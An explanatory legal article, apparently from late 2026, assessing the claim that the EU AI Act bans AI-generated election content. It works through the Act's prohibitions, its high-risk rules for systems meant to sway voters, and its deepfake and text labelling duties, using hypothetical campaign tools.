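# Does the EU AI Act ban AI-generated political content in elections?

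## The claim, and what the AI Act does ban

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. In 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, delaying some of its rules and banning more AI practices.

Some people believe the Act bans AI-generated political content during elections. A narrower version of the claim is that it bans election deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A wider version is that it bans any AI that influences voters. There seems to be no survey of how common the belief is, and no prominent politician, newspaper or scholar who could fairly be said to hold it.

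Every version of the claim is false as stated. The Act contains no general ban on political content, whether a person or a machine made it. But it does ban manipulation by AI, and a lawyer could cite that ban to defend the claim.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices outright, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The second level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell and use if the systems meet requirements such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. This level includes systems intended to influence how people vote, under point 8(b) of the Act's Annex III. The third level requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are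 talking to a chatbot or that a video is a deepfake. All other systems, which the Commission describes in its answers to common questions as the majority of AI systems, face no additional obligations.

The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the European Commission's example, the developer of a CV-screening tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer. In an election, the company behind an image generator would be a provider, and a political party that used it to make posters would be a deployer. A voter at home who makes a joke video of the prime minister is neither, because the Act leaves out purely personal, non-professional use. Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited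 AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025), criminal activity never counts as purely personal.

Most of the Act's rules apply to AI systems and to what people do with them. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designs and presents it. The prohibitions likewise forbid placing certain AI systems on the market, putting them into service or using them, so they don't ban a speech or a poster itself. The disclosure rules come closer to regulating messages, but they require a label, not removal.

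### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The original eight have applied since 2 February 2025, and a breach carries the Act's heaviest penalty, a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million, and each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national authority that supervises the market.

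None of the eight mentions elections. The one that matters most for the claim is Article 5(1)(a), on harmful manipulation. The Commission had originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the final text, following amendments from the European Parliament, extends to manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban has four conditions:

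1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially. People's ability to make an informed decision suffers appreciably, and they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

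All four conditions must hold at once, and the European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the ban authoritatively, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

The claim is well supported on one condition of the ban, the use of a deceptive technique. The European Commission understands deception as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice, and a fabricated recording of a candidate easily fits that description. No human has to intend the deception, since a system that learned to mislead during training also counts. Failing to label a deepfake may itself amount to a deceptive technique.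 A footnote leaves open that a labelled deepfake could still fall under the ban if it distorts behaviour seriously enough and the other conditions hold. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong may escape the ban, but the Commission makes this conditional on nobody intending or deploying it for "sensitive contexts", and its examples are health, education and elections. A party whose voter-information bot invents polling hours therefore could not count on the same exception as the maker of a general chatbot.

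Material distortion is harder to establish, but a defender of the claim can still do so. A vote is a decision, and the Commission explicitly includes effects on how people form opinions and beliefs. The technique only has to be capable of such an effect, judged objectively on the available evidence, so nobody has to prove that it changed a particular vote. Following consumer law, the Commission considers the average member of the targeted group, but where a system tailors its messages to individuals, an authority may consider the individual instead. Lawful persuasion is not covered. The impairment must be substantial, and most campaigning, including much that is slanted and unpleasant, presumably falls short of that.

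Suppose a party asks an image generator for a picture of its candidate in front of a wind farm and prints it on an ordinary campaign poster under a slogan. The party is using an AI system, so it meets the first condition, but not the others. The picture hides nothing from passers-by, who know what a campaign poster is and can weigh it like any other. It doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide, and it harms no one. The answer would be the same if the picture were a caricature of the rival as a puppet.

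In a much nastier case, a campaign contractor runs a system that searches voters' social media accounts for supporters of the other side, then phones them in the cloned voice of a friend or relative to tell them that the election is a day later than it is. The technique is plainly deceptive. One of the Commission's own examples is a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate someone's friend or relative for a scam, and the main difference here is that the target loses a vote instead of money. The objective is to distort behaviour, and voters who stay at home on polling day because of the call have made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The system therefore meets three of the conditions in Article 5(1)(a), and whether it breaks that provision depends on the fourth.

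### Is a distorted vote a significant harm?

The Act doesn't define significant harm. In its guidelines, the European Commission lists the main types as physical, psychological, financial and economic, and a misled voter has usually suffered none of them. The Commission says that broader societal harm may compound these types, but that the effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. It also wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because they carry the highest fines. On that reading, a distorted vote alone is not significant harm.

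A defender of the claim could reply that calling these the *main* types of harm leaves room for others. Two of the factors for judging severity are how many people the harm reaches and whether it can be reversed, and an election result affects a whole electorate and stands for four or five years. The Commission also wants authorities to consider systemic and indirect effects as well as immediate ones, and it cites recital 28, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which names democracy among the values that manipulative AI can offend against. These replies seem stronger for the phone calls than for a false advert. Turning up a day late and losing the chance to use a basic political right looks much more like an injury to a person than believing a lie about a candidate and still voting.

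In *Is election integrity integral to the Artificial Intelligence Act?* (2024), the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support organisations, considered several possible harms: a changed vote, a decision not to vote, unrest like that at the US Capitol, an altered election result, and an authoritarian government coming to power. It doubted whether any of these counts as harm under the Act. Even if one did, an authority would have to measure it, trace it to a particular AI system and show how likely it was.

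EPD then applied the test to different technologies. Microtargeting in the style of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that profiled voters from Facebook data, was one of the better fits. It matches the opening words of the ban, and precedents make a repeat likely. Recommender systems and ad-delivery software fit less well because their link to any harm is indirect and hard to measure. For chatbots, EPD gave the example of a financial harm, in which a bot extorts money for a party or campaign.

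The chatbot example suggests that the ban probably covers some campaign conduct that causes financial or physical harm. If a cloned voice persuades pensioners to "donate" their savings to a candidate, the harm is financial, which is on the Commission's list. If a bot incites its users to attack election workers, the harm is physical. Both could be illegal under Article 5(1)(a), but the politics is incidental, because the same conduct would break the same rule outside an election.

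EPD had hoped that the Commission would supply examples and take a broad view of significant harm. After the guidelines came out, EPD's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* complained that they did not focus directly on elections or give concrete election examples. The Commission has not said that covert voter manipulation is allowed, but a national authority that wanted to act against it would have no worked example to rely on. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers the phone-call system.

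Legal commentary reflects the same uncertainty and seems divided at first. Panagopoulou (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, considers the risks of AI in elections to be in some cases "intolerable" within the meaning of Article 5, particularly when they lead to the manipulation of citizens. But *AI Act Comes into Force* (2024), by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that monitors elections and online debate, states that none of the prohibitions explicitly addresses risks to democracy.

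The two positions are closer than they look. Democracy Reporting International also names three prohibitions that could still bear on elections: subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and biometric systems that infer political opinions. It criticises Article 5 for leaving points unexplained, including the meaning of significant harm. Panagopoulou invokes Article 5 in a single sentence without working through the harm condition, then recommends that legislators criminalise harmful deepfakes that lead to political manipulation. That recommendation would have little point if the Act already banned them all. So even Panagopoulou, the scholar most sympathetic to the claim, supports only the much narrower view that some manipulative uses of AI in elections may be illegal.

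### Vulnerable voters, and opinions read from faces

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the test for manipulation, its test involves material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. An example might be a system that finds elderly people with failing memories and exploits their fear of losing a pension until they vote a certain way.

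The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities gives the claim limited support. The harm has to fall on the person concerned or on another person. The wording omits the "group of persons" that appears in the ban on manipulation, so an argument from harm to the electorate as a whole is weaker here. The ban also protects only certain groups. The European Commission accepts people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of a specific social or economic situation, and sometimes people who are temporarily unemployed or in debt. It excludes grievances and loneliness because anyone may experience them. Much political messaging appeals to grievances, and a system that stokes them would have to meet the conditions of the manipulation ban instead to be prohibited.

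Article 5(1)(g) is different, because here politics is in the text. It bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by their bodily data, such as a face or a voice, in order to deduce or infer their political opinions, along with their race, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Nobody has to show harm. A canvassing app that photographed whoever opened the door and guessed their party from their features would break it, and so, by analogy with an example in the Bundesnetzagentur's guide, would a platform that analysed users' photos to decide who sees which party's adverts. (The regulator's example concerns sexual orientation.)

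This is the clearest case of Article 5 applying to campaign practice. It restricts how parties sort voters, whatever content they then send them. A party may not infer voters' opinions from their faces. If it infers them from postcodes, purchases or survey answers, this ban doesn't apply, though data protection law may.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The amending regulation of July 2026 added two points to Article 5, which the Commission counts together as the ninth prohibited practice. They took effect on 2 December 2026. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaging in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is the same as for the older prohibitions.

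The European Union's text sets different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts and no sexual activity.

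The new ban in point (ba) makes no exception for politicians or election campaigns. It covers a fake sex tape of a candidate, including one made for a rival campaign, whether or not the tape causes voters significant harm. The ban was partly a response to AI-generated intimate images of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, that circulated in early May 2026, according to *The EU simplifies the AI Act and bans ‘nudifier’ apps*, a Euronews report by Kiorri and Yilmaz (2026).

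The new ban does not cover a fake video of the same candidate taking a bribe, insulting pensioners or conceding defeat. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal Bans Non-Consensual Deepfake Content* (2026), a company blog post, specifies sexual or intimate content, but someone who read only the title would conclude that any deepfake made without its subject's permission is now illegal. That would include nearly all hostile election deepfakes, since hardly any have permission. The title of the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) is harder to misread. Draft guidelines on the new ban are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

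The timing may add to the confusion, because the ban on some deepfakes took effect on 2 December, the same day a grace period ended for older generative AI systems. Providers of those systems must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This duty covers synthetic content generally, but people could easily remember the two rules as a single ban on deepfakes.

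## The Commission's reading: systems meant to sway voters are high-risk, not banned

Annex III of the AI Act, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one (point 8(b)). It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as the tools campaigns use for administration and logistics. The Act's preamble, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, bases the high-risk classification on the risks of "undue external interference with the right to vote" and of damage to democracy and the rule of law.

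Point 8(b) is hard to reconcile with the broad claim that the Act bans any AI that influences voters, because legislators would have had no reason to write safety requirements for a product that nobody may sell. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm in paragraph 68 that classifying systems as high-risk "does not mean that their use is prohibited". However, a high-risk system meant to influence voters is still illegal if it meets all the conditions of an Article 5 prohibition, and other laws may restrict it too.

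The Commission released the draft on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation closed on 23 June. The final version is due by the end of 2026, but as of early December the Commission does not appear to have adopted it. Even the final version will not be binding. Still, the law firm Jones Day, in its briefing *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects national authorities to use it as a benchmark, so the examples in it matter a good deal.

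### What high-risk status requires

Jones Day lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration in an EU database among the duties for high-risk systems. The provider must also write technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment, a check before release that the system meets the requirements. The provider of a chatbot that canvasses voters, for example, would have to identify and reduce risks to people's rights, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, and design it so that a person can supervise and stop it. A party that only deploys the chatbot has lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions and put someone competent in charge of oversight.

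The conformity assessment of an election system involves no outside inspectors. A recital in the European Union's amending regulation indicates that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that involve an independent assessment body. The chatbot's provider would therefore do its own check. No authority would have to approve the chatbot in advance or read the campaign's messages.

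None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a research note for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. France will therefore elect its next president in spring 2027, before any high-risk duty applies to the AI systems that the campaigns use.

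Some systems may avoid the high-risk rules for longer. Under the amended Act, those rules apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Later copies of the same model are also exempt. A persuasion chatbot released in November 2027 and never redesigned could still be talking to voters before the 2029 European Parliament elections without having met any high-risk requirement. Developers update such products often, so the exemption may not help many of them. The bans in Article 5 apply to old systems too.

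### Intention counts, effect does not

The European Commission divides point 8(b) into two conditions. The system's intended purpose must be to influence an election's outcome or people's voting behaviour, and people must be directly exposed to its output.

Voting behaviour includes whether people vote, whom they vote for, and whether they cast a blank or spoiled ballot. The rule therefore covers a system that gets a party's own supporters to the polls as well as one that tries to convert its opponents. It applies to local, regional, national and European votes, whoever deploys the system. The Commission expects deployers to include advocacy groups as well as parties and candidates. Media outlets are often outside the rule, but perhaps not if a party runs them or if they offer a voting advice tool.

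Whether a system is high-risk under this rule depends on the purpose that the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Nobody has to show that it changed a vote. A program advertised as a way to win over undecided voters can be high-risk even if it doesn't work. A general video recommender that shifts thousands of votes as a by-product is not, because the Commission explicitly excludes systems that are only "incidentally capable" of swaying an election.

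"Outcome" is broader than voting behaviour, and the Commission's example is the redrawing of constituency boundaries. The example is puzzling because voters are affected by the new boundaries but not obviously exposed to the output of the software that drew them. A boundary-drawing tool may therefore meet the first condition but not the second.

In the draft, the European Commission says that political influencing "is a legitimate activity" as long as it complies with EU and national law, and that high-risk status isn't meant to restrict the development or use of AI for it. The Commission treats point 8(b) as product safety law for systems that people use legitimately. It leaves manipulation and foreign interference to other instruments, such as the political advertising regulation and the Digital Services Act, and to the few prohibitions in Article 5.

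The cloned-voice phone calls that gave voters the wrong polling day were meant to reduce turnout, and voters heard them directly. If Article 5 turned out not to ban the system behind the calls, that system would therefore meet both conditions of point 8(b). But a contractor willing to run such a scheme is unlikely to file a conformity assessment for it, so the high-risk rules would do little more than give an authority another breach to pursue.

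### One party, four tools

Suppose a party buys an AI slogan generator, tone checker, chatbot and ad-targeting system for a campaign. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, has an example similar to each.

The slogan generator drafts lines for posters and leaflets, and staff choose which ones to publish. On the Commission's reading, it is out of scope because it helps to prepare campaign material and is not "intended to influence the outcome of an election". Taken literally, that is odd, since campaign slogans are meant to influence elections. The better reason may be that voters are not *directly* exposed to the generator's output, because staff decide what voters see.

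The tone checker goes through leaflets that staff have already written, flags unclear or counterproductive wording and suggests changes. The Commission accepts that it could be within point 8(b), but considers that it could be exempt under Article 6(3). That provision exempts a listed system if it does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
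- improves the result of work that a human has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment that comes later

The tone checker relies on the exemption for systems that improve completed human work. The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and a tool that replaced the leaflet with a substantially different one would no longer be improving it. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must record its reasoning before release and register the system in the EU database. A national authority can overrule the provider, and can also fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

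The chatbot on the party's website is high-risk because its purpose is to persuade voters to support the party's candidate, and voters read its answers directly. It would still be high-risk if an employee watched the conversations, since the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status. Giving only honest answers would not change its status either. The Commission also counts AI voting advice applications as high-risk, even though a neutral organisation may run them, because matching people with the closest party can steer their preferences. (A questionnaire with fixed scoring is not an AI system, so the Act doesn't apply to it.) A neutral bot that tells people, on behalf of the election authorities, where and when to vote is out of scope.

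The ad-targeting system, which decides which voters see which of the party's adverts, is also high-risk. It usually cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, which is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or likely behaviour. Choosing the voters most likely to respond to an advert about pensions would normally involve profiling, but sorting people only by age or sex does not necessarily count. A system that did only that might not be excluded from the exemption, but it would still have to meet one of the four conditions, and none of them fits the delivery of adverts well.

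The draft guidelines treat the first two tools inconsistently. A program that invents a slogan is out of scope, so its provider doesn't have to register it, while one that tidies up a human-written slogan may be in scope but exempt, in which case its provider must still register it. The slogan generator's exclusion depends on one example in a non-binding draft, and the final guidelines could easily remove the inconsistency. If the Commission did so by bringing the generator into scope, the generator would struggle to qualify for the exemption, because there is no completed human work for it to improve.

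Under that draft, making political content with AI usually isn't high-risk, even when the content is dishonest. If staff use an image generator to fake a video of their rival taking a bribe and then post it themselves, point 8(b) probably doesn't apply to the generator, for the same reason it doesn't apply to the slogan tool. Labelling duties and other laws may still apply. The high-risk category depends on what a system is for and who is exposed to its output, not on whether the content is true, so a canvassing chatbot is high-risk even if everything it says is accurate.

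### When the tool also sends the message

The slogan generator in the Commission's example is out of scope provided it produces content for the party to review and deliver, "without further disseminating it". If the party upgraded to a version that writes a message for each voter and sends it by text, the tool would almost certainly be high-risk, because voters would be directly exposed to its output and it would no longer just help staff prepare material. The Commission doesn't give this case as an example.

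Splitting the work between two programs would probably not avoid the high-risk classification. The European Commission wants authorities to assess linked AI systems as a whole, including AI agents that coordinate with one another, when their combined purpose or joint output materially influences an individual decision. If the slogan generator feeds the ad-targeting system automatically, the pair would probably count as one high-risk system. The rule seems to have been written for decisions such as awarding a benefit, so it doesn't fit voting perfectly, but a vote is also an individual decision.

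It is harder to classify a system that drafts the messages, waits for an employee to click "approve" and then sends them to 50,000 people. The employee has reviewed the content, as in the Commission's example, but the system delivers it. Under the Commission's draft, the system is probably high-risk, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. A provider could reply that human review is what keeps the slogan generator out of scope. That argument seems weak if the employee saw only a sample of the messages, and stronger if the employee chose and edited a single text.

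The messages would not become illegal either way. If the system is high-risk, its provider would have to meet the duties that apply to such systems, and from December 2027 the party could still send messages with a system that complied.

### What the critics want changed

EPD had long argued that the intention requirement would leave almost nothing in the high-risk category, and that even microtargeting of political adverts hardly fitted the wording. But *Intentionality Unlocked*, EPD's response to the draft, finds the scope broader than expected and welcomes the worked examples, which include ad targeting. Its remaining objections concern recommender systems, voter analytics and general-purpose chatbots.

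EPD wants a separate entry for recommenders specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content, because the draft mentions specialised recommenders only in connection with adverts. Such a system already seems to meet the Commission's test, since somebody has directed it towards electoral influence. But that would be hard to prove, because intended purpose depends largely on what the provider writes in its documents and marketing, and a platform that secretly demoted one party would be unlikely to disclose it there. Adding the example would make the rule clearer but would not make intended purpose easier to prove.

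The objection about voter analytics points to a larger gap. The Commission excludes systems that polling and social research agencies use to analyse and present information objectively. EPD replies that campaigns can use the same kind of analysis for microtargeting, as Cambridge Analytica did, and argues that a system should be in scope if its output feeds directly into efforts to influence voters. The Commission's rule on linked systems partly answers this, at least where the analysis feeds straight into ad delivery. It does less about a program that gives canvassers a list of persuadable households. The program profiles people, but profiling only removes the exemption for systems that already fall within point 8(b). Annex III may keep the program out of that point because it requires people to be directly exposed to a system's output, and voters never see the list. Guidelines can't change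 that requirement, since they can't amend the Act.

The Commission's draft is hard to follow on general-purpose chatbots, as EPD points out. It gives two examples of chatbots that are not high-risk, one that clearly refuses to give voting advice and one that provides only neutral, factual information about elections. EPD infers that a chatbot without such safeguards may count as a voting advice tool, but says this is "somewhat buried in the drafting" and asks the Commission to state which safeguards are enough.

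Under the general part of the draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with the passage on elections, which requires a system to be *specifically* intended to affect votes. Any popular chatbot that readily recommends a party could be high-risk under the general test, but hardly any would be under the election test. The Commission needs to specify in the final guidelines which test prevails, because many more voters are likely to ask a general chatbot for advice than to use a party's own.

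### When a party adapts a general chatbot

Few parties will build a language model. A party is more likely to give a general chatbot its manifesto and a set of instructions, then put the chatbot on the party's website to win over visitors. Article 25 of the Act determines who then has the provider's duties.

If the company behind the chatbot has properly excluded electoral persuasion, the party has changed the system's intended purpose and made it high-risk. Under Article 25(1), as the European Commission summarises it, the party then takes on the provider's obligations. If the company hasn't excluded such uses, the chatbot may already be high-risk, with the company as its provider. But anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system also takes on a provider's obligations, unless a contract allocates them differently. A party's chatbot will nearly always carry the party's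 name, so in either case the party is probably responsible for risk management, documentation and the conformity assessment.

A party that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system may get little help from the company that built it. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, that company is no longer the provider of the adapted system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, known limitations and access for testing. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A term of use that keeps a general chatbot out of the high-risk category could therefore also leave the party responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

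Article 25(4) may soften this. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any AI system or model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act does not specify how this duty fits with the company's right to refuse help under Article 25(2). The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, in which it will also need to settle whether writing instructions for a general chatbot is enough to change its intended purpose.

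## What must be labelled, and by whom

The high-risk duties start in December 2027, but the disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The disclosure duties cover ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, so an image generator outside point 8(b) may still be subject to them. Article 50 requires transparency about AI but "does not restrict what AI can be used for", as the law firm Paul, Weiss correctly says in its briefing *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*.

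Article 50, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces as amended, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must also inform people subjected to biometric categorisation or emotion recognition, which a campaign might use to gauge enthusiasm from faces at a rally.

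### What the provider has to build in

A chatbot's provider doesn't have to tell users that it is AI if this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, limit this exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A party's chatbot is open to anyone, including children and people who have never used one, so its provider should assume that it needs a notice. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but a sentence in the terms of use is not, nor is calling the bot an "assistant". A system that telephones voters must tell them in words that it is an AI. If it acts as an agent, carrying out tasks on somebody's behalf, it must also disclose whom it is acting for.

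The marking duty covers synthetic text, images, audio and video, political or not. The provider might embed an invisible watermark or add metadata to the file, and must also offer a way to detect the mark. The duty applies to summarising a text, replacing a face or synthesising someone's voice, but not to correcting grammar, translating a text or removing noise from a recording. The grace period that ended on 2 December 2026 covered only systems on the market before 2 August.

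A voter watching a video won't see a machine-readable mark, and the mark may not last. In *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) points out that taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or even re-saving it can destroy the evidence of origin. Kovalchuk gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which puts an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after 2 August but warns that text without a watermark may still be AI-generated.

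### What the deployer has to disclose

A deployer who makes a deepfake must add a label that people can see or hear without special tools, even if the content already carries the provider's hidden mark. The label must reach them by the time they first encounter the content. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, the European Commission wants the label repeated where possible.

Content can be a deepfake even if nobody intends to deceive. The test is whether it could mislead the audience the deployer can reasonably foresee, including any children and older people in it. The Commission also interprets "existing" persons, places and events broadly to include ones that could plausibly exist. On that reading, a photorealistic picture of an invented pensioner in an unheated flat is a deepfake. A court might read "existing" more literally.

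The labelling duty covers a lot of harmless material. An AI-generated poster of a party's own candidate in front of a wind farm is not a prohibited practice, but the party probably has to label it if it looks realistic, because it shows a real person in a scene that never happened. The candidate's consent makes no difference. Retouching a genuine photograph usually doesn't require a label, nor does replacing its background for purely aesthetic reasons, as long as the change has little effect on what people believe about the picture.

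The duty to label text is narrower, covering only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics and democratic processes. Opinions count as information, so the rule covers a party's article on pensions, but a three-word slogan may communicate too little to qualify. Text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission expects the review to address the substance of the text and include at least fact-checking. It also wants the public to be able to find out who is responsible and how to contact them. The exception no longer applies if the party then has an AI system rewrite the approved text.

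Deepfakes have no such exception. A party whose entire press office has checked a fake video still has to label it.

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), deployers can use a publicly available EU icon or an equivalent label, and can use spoken disclaimers for audio. The Commission and the AI Board have since assessed the code as adequate, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, although signing is not conclusive evidence, as Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes. Non-signatories must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

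### Who counts as a deployer in a campaign

According to the European Commission, the Act's exclusion for personal use covers deepfakes that private individuals share on social media. The Commission sets no limit on the size of the audience. The exclusion ends when the activity becomes professional, for instance because it regularly brings in money, or when the person acts for an organisation. If a volunteer makes videos on a party's instructions, the party is responsible for labelling them.

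Politicians who post as politicians are not private users either. The rules apply to professional content that politicians make for social media, according to Demokraatti's *EU sääntelee jatkossa myös poliitikkojen tuottamaa tekoälysisältöä* (2026), a news agency report drawing on an interview with Traficom, the Finnish regulator that supervises AI content. That reading seems right for a minister or a member of parliament. It is less certain for an unpaid, first-time candidate for a local council, but asking strangers for their votes is hardly personal, and the exclusion covers only activity that is both personal and non-professional.

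A party that commissions an advert is not the deployer if it has no control over whether or how the agency uses AI. The agency has that control, so it must make sure the label appears.

Reposts are the biggest gap in the labelling rules. Suppose a supporter, unprompted, makes a realistic fake video of a rival candidate, and the party's official account shares it. The supporter is exempt as a private user. The party has not used an AI system, and the Commission doesn't treat those who only pass on other people's content as deployers. Article 50 therefore seems to require no label from either. The Commission still encourages professional sharers to tell viewers that such content is AI-generated, and other laws may require them to. If the party had asked for the video, Article 50 would probably require a label.

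On the European Commission's reading, a deployer outside the EU must label a deepfake that it directs at people in the EU or posts on the globally accessible internet, even if it used an open-source model. Kovalchuk sees two further gaps in the Act, arguing that foreign states are beyond its jurisdiction and that someone who runs a modified open model on private computers never triggers the rules. As a statement of law, this goes too far, at least for private contractors. In practice, Kovalchuk is largely right, because an authority would first have to identify the people responsible for the deepfake and then collect a fine from them abroad.

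### Four items from one campaign

Suppose a party uses AI tools to make four items itself. Article 50 would require the following:

| Item | The tool's provider | The party |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fake video of a rival taking a bribe | Machine-readable mark | Clear label, at the latest when people first see it |
| Satirical clip with a realistic likeness of the rival | Machine-readable mark | Disclosure in a form that doesn't spoil the clip |
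| Picture of the rival as a dragon above parliament | Machine-readable mark | Nothing |
| AI-drafted speech, edited by staff and posted online | Machine-readable mark | Nothing, if staff reviewed the substance and the party takes editorial responsibility |

The bribe video would need a label even if the rival really had taken the bribe, because the footage would still not be authentic.

The satirical clip qualifies for the lighter rule only if viewers can easily tell that it is satire. The European Commission's example is an altered image that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock a policy decision. A discreet caption might be enough there, since a banner across the picture would ruin the joke. If content is partly informative and partly creative, the Commission wants the standard label. A realistic clip of the rival slurring through a speech, posted without a punchline on the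 party's news channel, would also need the standard label, even if the party later said it was a joke.

The dragon does not meet the definition of a deepfake because nobody could mistake it for something real. The Commission gives a human flying without mechanical aids as another example of unrealistic content, so even a photorealistic picture of the rival doing that would probably need no label.

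A candidate who delivers the speech in person is neither publishing a text nor showing the audience a deepfake. The text duty matters only once the party posts the speech on its website. The party probably qualifies for the exception if its staff checked the claims and rewrote weak passages, but not if they only corrected the punctuation. If the party instead generates a recording of the candidate reading the speech, the recording is a deepfake and needs a label, however much staff edited the words.

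### If the label is missing

Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 don't need a label, apparently even if a party reuses them in a later election. But AI-generated texts made before then do need one if the rule covers them and the party publishes them after that date.

The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies). That is less than half the maximum for a prohibited practice. Authorities must keep fines proportionate and can consider whether the offender acted deliberately. Traficom's director Jenni Koskinen said in the report Demokraatti published that the agency's first aim is to advise people and let them correct their mistakes. Anyone can report a suspected missing label to the agency.

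A missing label is much easier to prove than manipulation. Whether a contractor who phones voters in the cloned voice of a relative breaches Article 5 depends on what counts as significant harm. Article 50 has no harm condition, so the contractor breaches it by failing to disclose that the voice is synthetic.

Article 50 doesn't require anyone to delete unlabelled content. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall", but in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, both terms refer to taking AI systems off the market or out of use, not to taking posts offline. A party that forgot a label could add it and leave the video up. Article 99(1) lets member states adopt non-monetary enforcement measures, so a national authority might conceivably have the power to take an unlabelled video down. Even then, Article 50 wouldn't stop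 the party from reposting it with a label.

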